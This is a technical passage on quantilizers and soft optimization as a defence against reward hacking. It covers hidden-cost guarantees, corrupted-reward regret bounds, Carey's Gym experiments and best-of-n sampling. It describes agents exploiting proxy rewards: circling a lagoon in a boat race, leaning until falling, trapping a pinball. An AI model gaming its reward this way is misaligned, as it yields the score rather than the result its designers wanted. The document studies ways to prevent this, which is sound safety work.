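With k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1. The quantilizer's stated utility is then 0.95 and its expected hidden cost is at most 0.05, so its expected true utility is guaranteed to be at least 0.90.

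If the hidden cost is unrelated to stated utility, this quantilizer's true utility is 0.945 and a maximizer's is 0.995, so the guarantee lowers true utility by 0.05. The guarantee is worthwhile when the hidden cost falls on the highest-ranked actions, where a maximizer could lose far more.

For the tails in which near-optimal mass is M(ε) = C × ε^β, let g be the gap between the maximum and the threshold, so that q = C × g^β. The average shortfall within the top fraction is g × β/(β + 1), so the top-q average exceeds the threshold by g/(β + 1). The condition for the best q becomes C × g^(β+1)/(β + 1) = k, and the guaranteed value falls below the maximum by

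- g = ((β + 1)k/C)^(1/(β+1)).

Lost stated utility makes up β/(β + 1) of this gap, and the allowance for hidden cost makes up the remaining 1/(β + 1). The table gives the results for k = 0.005, C = 1 and a maximum utility of 1. Its values of β come from the earlier example in which utility peaks at the centre of a ball with 1, 2, 4, 10 or 20 dimensions.

| β | Best q | Stated utility | Limit on hidden cost | Guaranteed value | Guaranteed value of copying the base |
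|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.072 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The best q stays between about 0.05 and 0.2, but the guaranteed value drops from 0.96 to 0.23. For β = 10, most of the loss comes from good actions being rare rather than from hidden cost.

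Making the base distribution safer closes much less of the gap to the maximum utility of 1 when good actions are rare. If the designers reduce k a hundredfold, to 0.00005, the guaranteed value rises from 0.90 to 0.99 for β = 1 but from 0.23 to only 0.49 for β = 10. To guarantee 0.9 with β = 10, they would need to reduce k to about one in a trillion.

### When copying the base distribution is best

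The best choice is q = 1 if k is at least the average stated utility of the base distribution minus the utility of its worst action. At q = 1 the guaranteed value is the average minus k. If that is no higher than the utility of the worst action, dropping actions cannot raise the guarantee. This happens once k reaches 5.5 − 1 = 4.5 in the ten-action example and 0.5 for uniform utility.

If all actions have the same stated utility, copying is best for any positive k, because selection adds risk without increasing stated utility. If the base distribution contains some extremely bad actions, the quantilizer should at least drop those. For a normal distribution of utility with k equal to one standard deviation, the best q is about 0.82, and the guaranteed value is only 0.1 standard deviations higher than with copying.

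For a task that either succeeds or fails, the best q is either the base distribution's probability of success, p, or 1. If success is worth 1, the guaranteed value is (p − k)/q for any q of at least p. This is highest at q = p when k is less than p, where it equals 1 − k/p, and at q = 1 when k is greater than p. If people succeed 5% of the time and k is 0.01, the quantilizer should use q = 0.05, which guarantees 0.8. If k is 0.06, it should only copy people, and the guaranteed value is −0.01. Doing nothing would then be better, if it is safe and worth zero.

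### Why pure maximizing is ruled out

If k is positive and the base distribution has a finite average utility, letting q shrink towards zero destroys the guarantee. The guaranteed value can be written as

- (q × top-q average − k)/q.

The first term in the brackets is the top fraction's contribution to the average utility of the base distribution. If that average is finite, the contribution shrinks to zero as q does. Once the contribution is less than k, the guaranteed value is negative, and lowering q further drives it towards minus infinity. With uniform utility and k = 0.005, the guaranteed value is 0.90 at q = 0.1, about −4 at q = 0.001 and about −49 at q = 0.0001.

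This holds even if utility has no upper limit. For the Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a = 2.5, a best q exists even though no action is best. With k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.042, which guarantees a value of 3.5, compared with 1.6 from copying the base distribution.

The argument assumes that q can shrink without reaching a single best action. If the best action has base probability p, a maximizer that stays within the base distribution's range has an expected cost of at most k/p. This maximizer has the best guarantee if k is at most p times the utility gap between the best and second-best actions, which means k must be 0.1 or less in the ten-action example. When an action is a long plan or text, p is usually so small that this condition fails for any realistic k. A maximizer that goes outside the base distribution's range has no guarantee.

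### A ceiling on hidden cost

Maximizing can again give the best guarantee if the designers know that no action's hidden cost exceeds some ceiling M. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most the smaller of k/q and M. The ceiling makes no difference while q is at least k/M. Below k/M, lowering q raises expected stated utility without raising the cost limit, so the designers may as well lower q all the way to maximizing. Maximizing then guarantees true utility of at least the highest stated utility minus M.

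The designers therefore choose between the quantilizer with the best q and the maximizer. The maximizer guarantees more true utility if M is smaller than the gap between the highest stated utility and the quantilizer's guaranteed value. With k = 0.005, M must be below 0.1 for uniform utility. For β = 10, M can be anything below 0.77, because the quantilizer guarantees so little.

No third rule can guarantee more true utility than the better of these two. Let v now be the larger of the two guaranteed values, and again suppose that every action a with U(a) > v has a hidden cost of U(a) − v. This cost never exceeds M and averages at most k, and it leaves no action with a true utility above v.

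A ceiling on hidden cost also applies to actions that have zero probability under the base distribution. Suppose we add the eleventh action, with a stated utility of 50 and a base probability of zero, to the ten-action example with k = 2. If no hidden cost exceeds 20, a maximizer is guaranteed a true utility of at least 30, while the best quantilizer is guaranteed at least 4.17.

It is hard to find a ceiling M on the hidden cost that is low enough to be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming that the reward an agent observes is always close to the true reward, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, and it lost every race. Its true reward is near zero, so the hidden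 cost is nearly the whole observed reward. If M is as large as the whole range of utility, a maximizer is guaranteed no more than the lowest utility in that range.

### Regret against an agent that knows the true reward

Everitt and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that observes a reward in each state. True and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ. The agent can't tell which states are corrupt. Its regret is the average true reward per time step that an agent knowing the true rewards would get, minus its own. Regret therefore includes the effects of hidden cost, unlike the shortfall in stated utility.

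Some assumption about corruption is necessary. If any state could be corrupt in any way, the worst-case regret of every agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the share of corrupt states, called f here. (They write q for the number of corrupt states, which is unrelated to the quantile fraction.) They also assume an "easy" environment:

- the agent can get from any state to any other;
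- it can stay in any state for as long as it likes;
- for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of states have a reward below δ, so at least half have a reward of 0.5 or more.

Their quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. This is in effect a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over states and a reward threshold instead of a fixed q.

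By the third condition, at least a share 1 − δ of states pass the threshold. At most a share f of all states are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most f/(1 − δ). In the worst case, a corrupt state has a true reward of zero and every other state that passes has a reward of exactly δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

- δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². Since no agent can get more than 1 per step, the quantilizing agent's regret is at most

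- 1 − (1 − √f)².

If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

The combined guarantee gives a slightly tighter regret bound. Each corrupt state has a hidden cost of at most 1, so k is at most f. The third condition makes rewards at least as good as a uniform distribution, so a quantilizer with q = √(2f) has regret of at most √(2f), or about 0.045 for f = 0.001. This bound is tighter because Everitt and colleagues value every uncorrupted state that passes at only the threshold, although most are worth more.

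An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximizes observed reward, can do almost as badly as possible under the same assumptions. If n states might be corrupt and at least two are, its regret can reach 1 − 1/n, or 0.999 for n = 1,000. The same is true of an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. It cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it chooses the observed reward that seems to best indicate a high true reward, and that observed reward may come from a corrupt state.

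These are worst cases. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would not help if the corrupt states were scattered at random, because a maximizer would then rarely reach one. But they argue that in practice the corrupt states tend to be the ones an agent prefers, as with the lagoon.

Adding randomness to an ordinary learner isn't enough. A softmax agent takes actions with higher estimated value more often, and an ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random. In one example, a single action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Both agents spend nearly all their time in the corrupt state. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states with equal probability, so it loses only half the available reward. It does better because its base distribution is uniform over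 states. If that distribution were uniform over actions, the quantilizer would usually end up in the corrupt state too.

Everitt and colleagues also tested the agents on a five-by-five grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method.

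| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents gave up almost no observed reward, averaging about 0.92, the same as Q-learning. Picking at random among the four goal tiles and the corrupt one would give a true reward of 0.72, close to what they got. With one goal tile, a random pick between it and the corrupt tile would give 0.45, but the agent with δ = 0.8 got only 0.049. The theorem gives that value of δ for one corrupt state in 25, but the grid doesn't meet the theorem's third condition because most tiles have a reward of only 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs, since an agent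 that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost no true reward.

### Why the general version is weaker

Usually an agent can't collect high reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Picking at random among high-reward policies would not help if most of them collected their reward from the same corrupt state. The general agent of Everitt and colleagues therefore looks for policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states. Each state in a policy's set must contribute at least δ, divided by the number of states in the set, to the policy's average observed reward. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets together and follows the policy that goes with it. If a share f′ of the states in these sets is corrupt, the regret is at most

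- 1 − δ × (1 − f′).

The formula is the same as before, but δ now has to be much smaller. If a policy moves around a loop of four states, two with a reward of 1 and two with none, each rewarding state contributes 0.25 per step on average. δ can therefore be at most 0.5, and the limit on regret is at least 0.5 even with no corruption. If an agent spends only a tenth of its time in rewarding states, the limit is at least 0.9.

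Part of this weakness comes from the comparison with an agent that knows the true rewards. The proof assumes that this agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, although it might also have to travel between rewarding states. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the general agent is also impractical because it must estimate the value of every fixed policy in advance.

They are more optimistic about particular cases. Circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning the boat race, so they expect a quantilizer could choose among many winning strategies by giving up about 20% of the observed reward.

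### Where a value for k could come from

Gillen (2023) objects in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that designers know neither the hidden cost nor how much of it is too much. The combined guarantee resolves the second problem but still needs a value for k. Gillen suggests using a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases like those it was trained on. Designers could get this bound by testing the stated utility on human-rated actions held back from training.

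Such bounds can be loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose true error was about 1.8%, a ninefold overestimate. With uniform utility and a true k of 0.005, a ninefold overestimate of k leads the designers to choose q = 0.3 instead of 0.1. They would believe they had guaranteed an expected utility of 0.70, but the true guarantee would be 0.83. The best q would guarantee 0.90, so overestimating k sacrifices fairly little guaranteed utility.

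Underestimating k, the expected harm of an action drawn from the base distribution, can be disastrous. Designers who see no harm in 10,000 ordinary actions and take k to be zero would choose the smallest possible q. But they can infer only, with 95% confidence, that harmful actions have a total base probability of at most about 0.0003. That limits k only if they also know the most harm an action can do. If that maximum is 1, k is at most 0.0003, and a quantilizer over uniform utility is guaranteed an expected true utility of about 0.98. If it is 1,000, k could be 0.3, and the guarantee drops to about 0.23. Human ratings also can't reveal harms that the raters fail to notice.

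### Other assumptions about the error

Knowing the average squared hidden cost as well as the average cost can improve the guarantee. Let e be the square root of the average squared cost. By the k/q limit, the squared cost averages at most e²/q within the top fraction, so the expected cost there is at most e/√q. For uniform utility, the best q is then e^(2/3), which guarantees a value of 1 − 1.5 × e^(2/3), or 0.93 when e = 0.01. Huang and colleagues find the same exponent for best-of-n, whose regret in general can't shrink faster than the 2/3 power of the reward model's root-mean-square error.

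Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from an assumed correlation r between stated and true reward under a reference policy, which corresponds to the base distribution. They maximize the lowest true reward consistent with that correlation. For a single choice, a rule P is guaranteed to improve on the base distribution by at least

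- r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of true reward. Here m is the gain in stated reward, in its own standard deviations, and χ² = Σ P(a)²/γ(a) − 1 measures how far the rule departs from the base distribution. The correlation determines how heavily to penalize that departure, much as k determines q.

A quantilizer's χ² divergence from the base distribution is (1 − q)/q. If proxy utility is normally distributed under the base distribution and has a correlation of 0.9 with true utility, the best q is about 0.2, which guarantees a gain of 0.64 standard deviations in true utility. At q = 0.01, the worst case is a loss of 1.8 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.8, the best q rises to about a third.

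Under this assumption, however, another rule does better than a quantilizer. It maximizes the formula by raising an action's probability in proportion to how far its stated utility exceeds a cutoff, while a quantilizer raises the probability of every action it keeps by the same factor. In tests on five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case rewards than an earlier method that penalized departures from the reference policy but treated a single stated reward as correct.

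Gillen finds another exception. If the designers have a probability distribution over possible true utilities and a limit on how badly it fits on average, the best rule sometimes drops the highest-ranked actions because their utilities are too uncertain. If they have only a limit on the average error, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

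## When quantilizing beats imitating or maximizing

A quantilizer has the best guarantee only if hidden effects can't make an action much better than its stated utility suggests. The guarantees so far mostly assume that hidden effects are harms. Carey drops this assumption by writing true reward as U(a) + I(a), where U(a) is the stated utility and I(a) is an implicit reward, positive or negative, that the agent doesn't know. Hidden cost, c(a) = −I(a), is the case where I(a) is never positive.

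The demonstrations that form the base distribution give the agent some information about the implicit reward. Carey assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k under the base distribution. Because hidden benefits now offset hidden harms, k limits the net harm of ordinary behaviour. Carey then looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed value. That rule depends on what else the designers know. In the table, B is the largest implicit reward any action can have, and M is the greatest hidden harm.

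| What the designers know | Best rule | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward is at most B | Quantilizer | Top-q average − k/q − B(1 − q)/q |
| Implicit reward is at least −M | Copy of the base distribution, or maximizer | The larger of average − k and maximum − M |
| Neither limit | Copy of the base distribution | Average − k |

### When hidden benefits have a limit

If no implicit reward exceeds B, then B − I(a) is never negative, and it averages at most B + k under the base distribution. It therefore behaves like a hidden cost, and its average under a quantilizer is at most (B + k)/q. Rearranging gives

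- expected implicit reward ≥ B − (B + k)/q = −k/q − B(1 − q)/q.

The last term is there because the actions a quantilizer drops may be the ones whose hidden benefits made ordinary behaviour acceptable. Designers should therefore choose q as if the base cost were k + B. In the ten-action example with k = 2, the best q is 0.6 when B = 0, which guarantees 4.17. When B = 1, the best q is 0.8, which guarantees 3.75. Once B reaches 2.5, no quantilizer guarantees more than the 3.5 from copying.

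Carey also proves that no other rule has a better guarantee. The proof takes the action whose probability a rule raises by the largest factor, puts all the harm on that action, and gives every other action a benefit of B.

When actions form a continuous range, such as the force on a robot's joint, a smooth base distribution gives each exact action a probability of zero. Any rule that always picks a single action therefore has no guarantee. Carey points out that this includes rules that combine imitation with optimization by picking the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations.

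### When only hidden harms have a limit

Suppose that no action does more than M of hidden harm, but hidden benefits can be any size. Maximizing guarantees at least the highest stated utility minus M, and imitating the base distribution guarantees at least its average stated utility minus k. A quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 can guarantee less than either.

In the ten-action example, let M be 5. Suppose the action worth 1 has a hidden benefit of 25 and each of the others has a hidden harm of 5, so the average implicit reward is −2. The copy gets 3.5 and the maximizer gets 5. A quantilizer with q = 0.6 gets only 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, because it never takes the action with the hidden benefit and doesn't always take the one with the highest stated utility.

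Carey's Theorem 8 is meant to show that no rule can beat the better of copying and maximizing. The printed version is stronger. It says that for every rule, some implicit reward limits the rule's true reward to at most average − k and also to at most maximum − M. This is false whenever those two values differ. In the example they are 3.5 and 5, and no implicit reward can reduce the maximizer's true reward to 3.5.

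The proof splits a rule into two parts. With probability λ the rule copies the base distribution, and otherwise it follows a second rule that never takes some action the base distribution does take. A large hidden benefit on that action allows a harm of M on everything the second rule does. The whole rule then gets at most

- λ × (average − k) + (1 − λ) × (maximum − M).

This weighted average can exceed the smaller value but not the larger. Carey says it can't exceed either, but the weaker bound is enough to support the conclusion that either copying or maximizing has the best guarantee.

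A shorter argument gives the same bound. Let v be the larger of the two guaranteed values, and suppose each action a has implicit reward v − U(a). Then no harm exceeds M, the average implicit reward is at least −k, and every action is worth v, so no rule can average more than v. With M = 20 in the ten-action example, v is 3.5 and the largest hidden benefit the argument needs is 2.5. Modest hidden benefits can therefore remove the quantilizer's advantage.

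Designers who know both limits can treat B − I(a) as a hidden cost of at most B + M. The earlier result for capped costs then applies, so the best guarantee comes from either a maximizer or the best quantilizer for a base cost of k + B.

### When neither has a limit

If hidden harms and benefits can both be of any size, only an exact copy of the base distribution guarantees a limit on loss. Any other rule takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. Carey's proof assigns a harm to the first action and a benefit to the second, sized to cancel out on average under the base distribution. Under the other rule, the harm outweighs the benefit on average, and scaling both up makes the loss as large as we like.

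A very mild quantilizer has the same problem. With q = 0.99, it takes the action worth 10 with probability 0.101 and the action worth 1 with probability 0.091, instead of 0.1 each. If the first has a hidden harm of a million and the second a hidden benefit of a million, the quantilizer loses about 10,000 on average.

The assumption of limited benefits fits well for a game with a known score and one forbidden trick, but it may not fit for an agent that acts in the wider world, where Taylor worries about butterfly effects.

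### Discarding the highest-scoring actions

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, although a stated utility is often least reliable for them. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asks why it doesn't discard them as well as the low-scoring ones.

If the designers know only the average hidden cost, discarding the highest-utility actions lowers the guarantee. With k = 2 and q = 0.6, the quantilizer in the ten-action example keeps the actions worth 5 to 10 and guarantees 4.17. A rule that keeps the actions worth 4 to 9 has the same limit on hidden cost, because the designers can't rule out that all of the cost lies on those actions. But it averages 6.5 instead of 7.5, so it guarantees only 3.17.

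The answer changes if the stated utility is known to become much less accurate for the highest-rated actions. Suppose the action rated 10 could be overrated by up to 20, and every other action by at most 1. Always taking the action rated 9 then guarantees a utility of at least 8. Giving the action rated 10 any probability lowers the guaranteed expected utility, since its true utility could be −10. The best rule therefore discards the top action and doesn't need to randomize.

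Gillen's exception in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* works in a similar way. The designers have a limit on how badly their beliefs about true utility fit on average. A true utility far below the estimate uses up much of that limit if the beliefs allow the action only a narrow range of utilities, but little if the range is wide. High-scoring but uncertain actions therefore expose the agent to larger losses in the worst case. Gillen calculated the best rule numerically for some invented examples, and in some of them it excluded the highest-scoring actions.

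Expected true utility can peak well below the highest stated utility. In *AISC team report* (2023), a team from AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, calculated the expected true utility at each level of stated utility. In one example, the errors were normally distributed with a mean of zero, but their spread varied randomly from action to action. Actions with extreme stated utility mostly had a large spread, so expected true utility was highest when stated utility was close to the average, and fell back towards the overall mean as stated utility rose further. With several sources of error, expected true utility rose and fell more than once.

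An agent with correct beliefs about the errors could simply choose the action with the highest expected true utility. The team warns that the result can depend heavily on beliefs that are hard to specify, so designers who misjudge the errors could discard the wrong actions.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments for reinforcement learning. In each task, the agents received a reward that differed from the true one.

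| Task | Reward given to the agents | True reward | Human trajectories | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | Distance to the right at each step | −1 per step until the finish | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper: move a one-legged robot | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
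| Video Pinball: an Atari game | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked human trajectories (recordings of complete attempts) by the given reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. The imitation baseline was a network trained on all the trajectories. The maximizers were standard reinforcement learners (SARSA, PPO and Rainbow, respectively) trained on the given reward. The results cover five random seeds.

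The paper's text gives the range of quantile fractions Carey tested as 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since Carey's discussion of the results also refers to q = 0.01.

The quantilizers obtained more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. This is only modest evidence for quantilizing, because Carey designed the tasks so that maximizing the given reward would go wrong, and plain imitation avoided the same failures. The comparison with imitation is more informative and less favorable to the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

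### Why the results did not follow the theory

Quantilizing succeeded most clearly in Hopper, although in theory it should have worked best in Video Pinball. Video Pinball's implicit reward is a penalty and can never be positive, so B is zero. The implicit rewards in Mountain Car and Hopper have no such limit.

One reason is that the theorems compare worst cases, whereas each experiment has one particular implicit reward. Among the human trajectories in Hopper, leaning further forward was correlated with better performance, so selecting for lean selected better trajectories, as Carey notes. The theory allows this result but doesn't guarantee it.

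The tasks also differed in how much data they provided. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 trajectories to learn from in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball. Lowering q raised the given reward in Hopper and Mountain Car, as expected, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball. The Video Pinball result is therefore a poor test of the trade between stated utility and hidden cost, because the trained networks didn't reliably gain the stated utility that a quantilizer should.

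Imitating the best trajectories is also not quite the same as quantilizing, because a quantilizer ranks its options by expected utility, while a trajectory can score well through luck. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses agents that imitate only successful attempts. In one example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the demonstrators choose each equally often. Half of all attempts succeed, and 50.5% of those successes come from the better option, so imitating them raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that knew the expected utilities would always choose the better option and succeed 50.5% of the time.

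For a single choice, imitating the trajectories that pass a threshold multiplies each option's probability by its chance of passing and divides by the average chance. Because a chance can't exceed 1, this obeys the same cap as a quantilizer, but it can earn much less. Russo's general result implies that the gain in true reward is

- correlation × (standard deviation of true value) × (standard deviation of the chance of passing)/(average chance of passing).

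The correlation is between an option's true value and its chance of passing. Both standard deviations are computed over options drawn from the base distribution. A stricter threshold can raise the last factor while lowering the correlation.

Russo illustrates this with 100 options, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. One has an average reward of 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option passes 92% of the time, and a typical other option passes about 30% of the time. At 0.99, the good option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical other option 6.4%, so imitating the passing attempts makes the good option rarer. The threshold applies to the true reward, so the loss comes entirely from selecting lucky attempts.

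It is unclear how much luck affected Carey's tasks. Russo shows that an exact imitator of the selected attempts would reproduce their success in an environment with no randomness, but Carey's networks were only approximate imitators.

### Later tests

Few experiments have tested quantilizers directly. In the main earlier one, a grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues, quantilizing agents got far more true reward than Q-learning. Carey adds that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently developed a form of quantilizing in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world. The posts on quantilization that LessWrong lists after Carey's are mostly theoretical, and the AI Safety Camp team was still working on empirical tests when it published its report in 2023.

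Benjamin Kolb, a member of that team, proposed a larger test for the 2025 camp in *Scalable Soft Optimization*. Kolb planned to adapt soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that favours better actions without always taking the best one. A smooth cap on total reward would leave the agent with little to gain from going beyond a chosen threshold. Kolb suggested testing the method on standard tasks with deliberate loopholes, or on small language models with a larger reward model standing in for true utility. Kolb also noted that in a random environment the agent doesn't control the whole trajectory, so aiming for high-scoring trajectories can make it seek or avoid risk. No published results appear to have followed.

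Recent work has examined related rules instead. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, rather than always taking the top one, in models that control robots. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) develops ways to balance a proxy reward against staying close to the base distribution.

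*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, describes quantilizers as unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure. Carey's experiments can't settle this, because they used simple tasks that people could already demonstrate, on which quantilizing probably gives up the least expected utility.

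## Best-of-n and other selection rules compared with the quantilizer

Best-of-n, which keeps the best of n draws from the base distribution, is a practical substitute for a quantilizer because the agent never has to rank every possible action. Under the same limit on hidden cost, it obtains somewhat less stated utility than a quantilizer. Developers often use it to choose among a language model's answers, scoring them with a reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is). Much of the evidence on selecting too strongly on an imperfect score comes from this use.

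### Sampling instead of ranking every action

A more general rule draws N actions and picks one at random from the m with the highest stated utility. Best-of-n is the case m = 1. The draws are interchangeable, so the probability P(a) that the rule takes action a is N times the probability that the first draw is a and the rule picks it. The first draw is a with probability γ(a), and the rule picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/m. Therefore

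- P(a) ≤ N × γ(a) × (1/m) = (N/m) × γ(a).

Best-of-n has a cap of n, the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the quantilizer gets at least as much stated utility. The table compares the two for four base distributions. The normal and exponential rows give standard deviations above the mean.

| Stated utility under the base distribution | Best-of-10 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
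|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Normal | 1.54 | 1.755 | 2.51 | 2.665 |
| Exponential | 1.93 | 2.30 | 4.19 | 4.61 |
| Pareto, minimum 1, a = 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 10.5 |

If utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, best-of-n has an expected utility of n/(n + 1), while a quantilizer with q = 1/n has 1 − 1/(2n). For large n, best-of-n therefore falls short of the maximum by nearly twice as much. It needs 19 draws to match a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which raises the upper bound on expected hidden cost from 10k to 19k, where k is the expected hidden cost of a single draw from the base distribution. If utility is normally distributed, best-of-n needs 16 draws.

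If stated utility is continuous, so that ties never occur, best-of-n is a quantilizer with a random q. Given the value of the second-best draw, the best draw is a random sample from the part of the base distribution above that value, so the second-best draw acts as the threshold. The average of q is 2/(n + 1), or about 0.18 for n = 10. Sometimes q is much smaller, which is why the average of 1/q is as high as n.

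Best-of-n's expected true utility is therefore an average of the expected true utilities of quantilizers with different values of q. Whatever the hidden harms are, some fixed q does at least as well as best-of-n. Finding that q requires information about true utility, which the designers may not have.

Picking from the top m of N draws makes q vary less. The threshold is then the draw ranked m + 1, and the average q is (m + 1)/(N + 1). With uniform utility, picking from the top 10 of 100 draws gives a shortfall of 0.054, compared with 0.05 for an exact quantilizer with q = 0.1 and 0.091 for best-of-10. This takes ten times as many draws as best-of-10. Designers who already know the threshold can avoid the extra draws by drawing actions until one reaches it, which is exact quantilizing and takes 1/q draws on average.

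### KL divergence and exponential reweighting

Research on language models usually measures a rule's departure from the base distribution by its KL divergence, the average logarithm of the factor by which the rule raises an action's probability:

- KL = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/γ(a)).

A quantilizer raises the probability of every action it keeps by a factor of 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q), or ln n when q = 1/n. Best-of-n with continuous utility has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier work often treated this formula as exact in general, though later proofs showed it is only an upper bound. At n = 10, the divergence is 2.30 for the quantilizer and 1.40 for best-of-n, and at n = 100 it is 4.61 and 3.62.

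Comparing rules at equal KL divergence therefore reverses their order. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1.40 has q = 0.25. With normal utility it gains 1.28σ over the base average, and best-of-10 gains 1.54σ. The most that any rule can gain at this KL divergence is 1.67σ, by exponential reweighting:

- P(a) = γ(a) × e^(U(a)/λ)/Z,

where λ is a positive number that the designers choose and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why no rule does better, take any other rule P′. The KL divergence of P′ from the exponential rule cannot be negative, and writing it out gives

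- Σ P′(a)U(a) ≤ λ × (KL of P′ from the base distribution + ln Z).

The two sides are equal only if P′ is the exponential rule, so any other rule with the same or lower KL divergence gets less stated utility.

Exponential reweighting keeps raising the ratio P(a)/γ(a) as utility increases, so it is not the best rule under a probability cap. When utility is normally distributed, the ratio has no upper limit, so no multiple of k bounds the expected hidden cost.

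A small KL divergence doesn't limit hidden cost either. Suppose a rule copies the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise takes one action whose base probability is one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, but it takes that action about 10,000 times as often as the base distribution does, so its hidden cost could be about 10,000k. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q = 0.92, which limits its hidden cost to 1.09k.

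Soft best-of-n is one of several sampling rules that approximate exponential reweighting. It draws n actions from the base distribution and picks one of them with probability proportional to e^(U(a)/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives the base distribution. For a fixed λ, the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and exact exponential reweighting shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

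Soft best-of-n also obeys a lower cap than ordinary best-of-n. If stated utilities span a range R, it picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/λ)), so by the argument above its cap is

- n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/λ)).

With n = 100 and λ = R/4, the cap is about 36. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the same expression as an upper bound on the rule's KL divergence.

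*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, proposes Best-of-Poisson, which keeps the best of a random number of draws, equal to 1 plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. Its cap is μ + 1, the average number of draws. When utility is uniform, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the exponential rule's at the same average utility.

### Limits from the average squared error

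The k/q limit uses only the average hidden cost. Theoretical work on best-of-n often assumes a known mean squared error ε² instead, which is the squared difference between stated and true utility, averaged over the base distribution. The difference can have either sign, so this assumption covers hidden benefits as well as hidden harms.

The earlier argument for the average squared hidden cost also works for errors of either sign, so a quantilizer's stated utility differs from its true utility by at most

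- ε/√q.

Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit about 3.2-fold instead of tenfold.

We can use it to limit regret, meaning the true utility of some better policy π* minus the quantilizer's. Let C∞ be the largest ratio of π*(a) to γ(a), and set q = 1/C∞. The better policy then obeys the quantilizer's cap, so three things hold:

- the true utility of π* exceeds its stated utility by at most ε√C∞;
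- the quantilizer's stated utility is at least that of π*;
- the quantilizer's true utility falls below its stated utility by at most ε√C∞.

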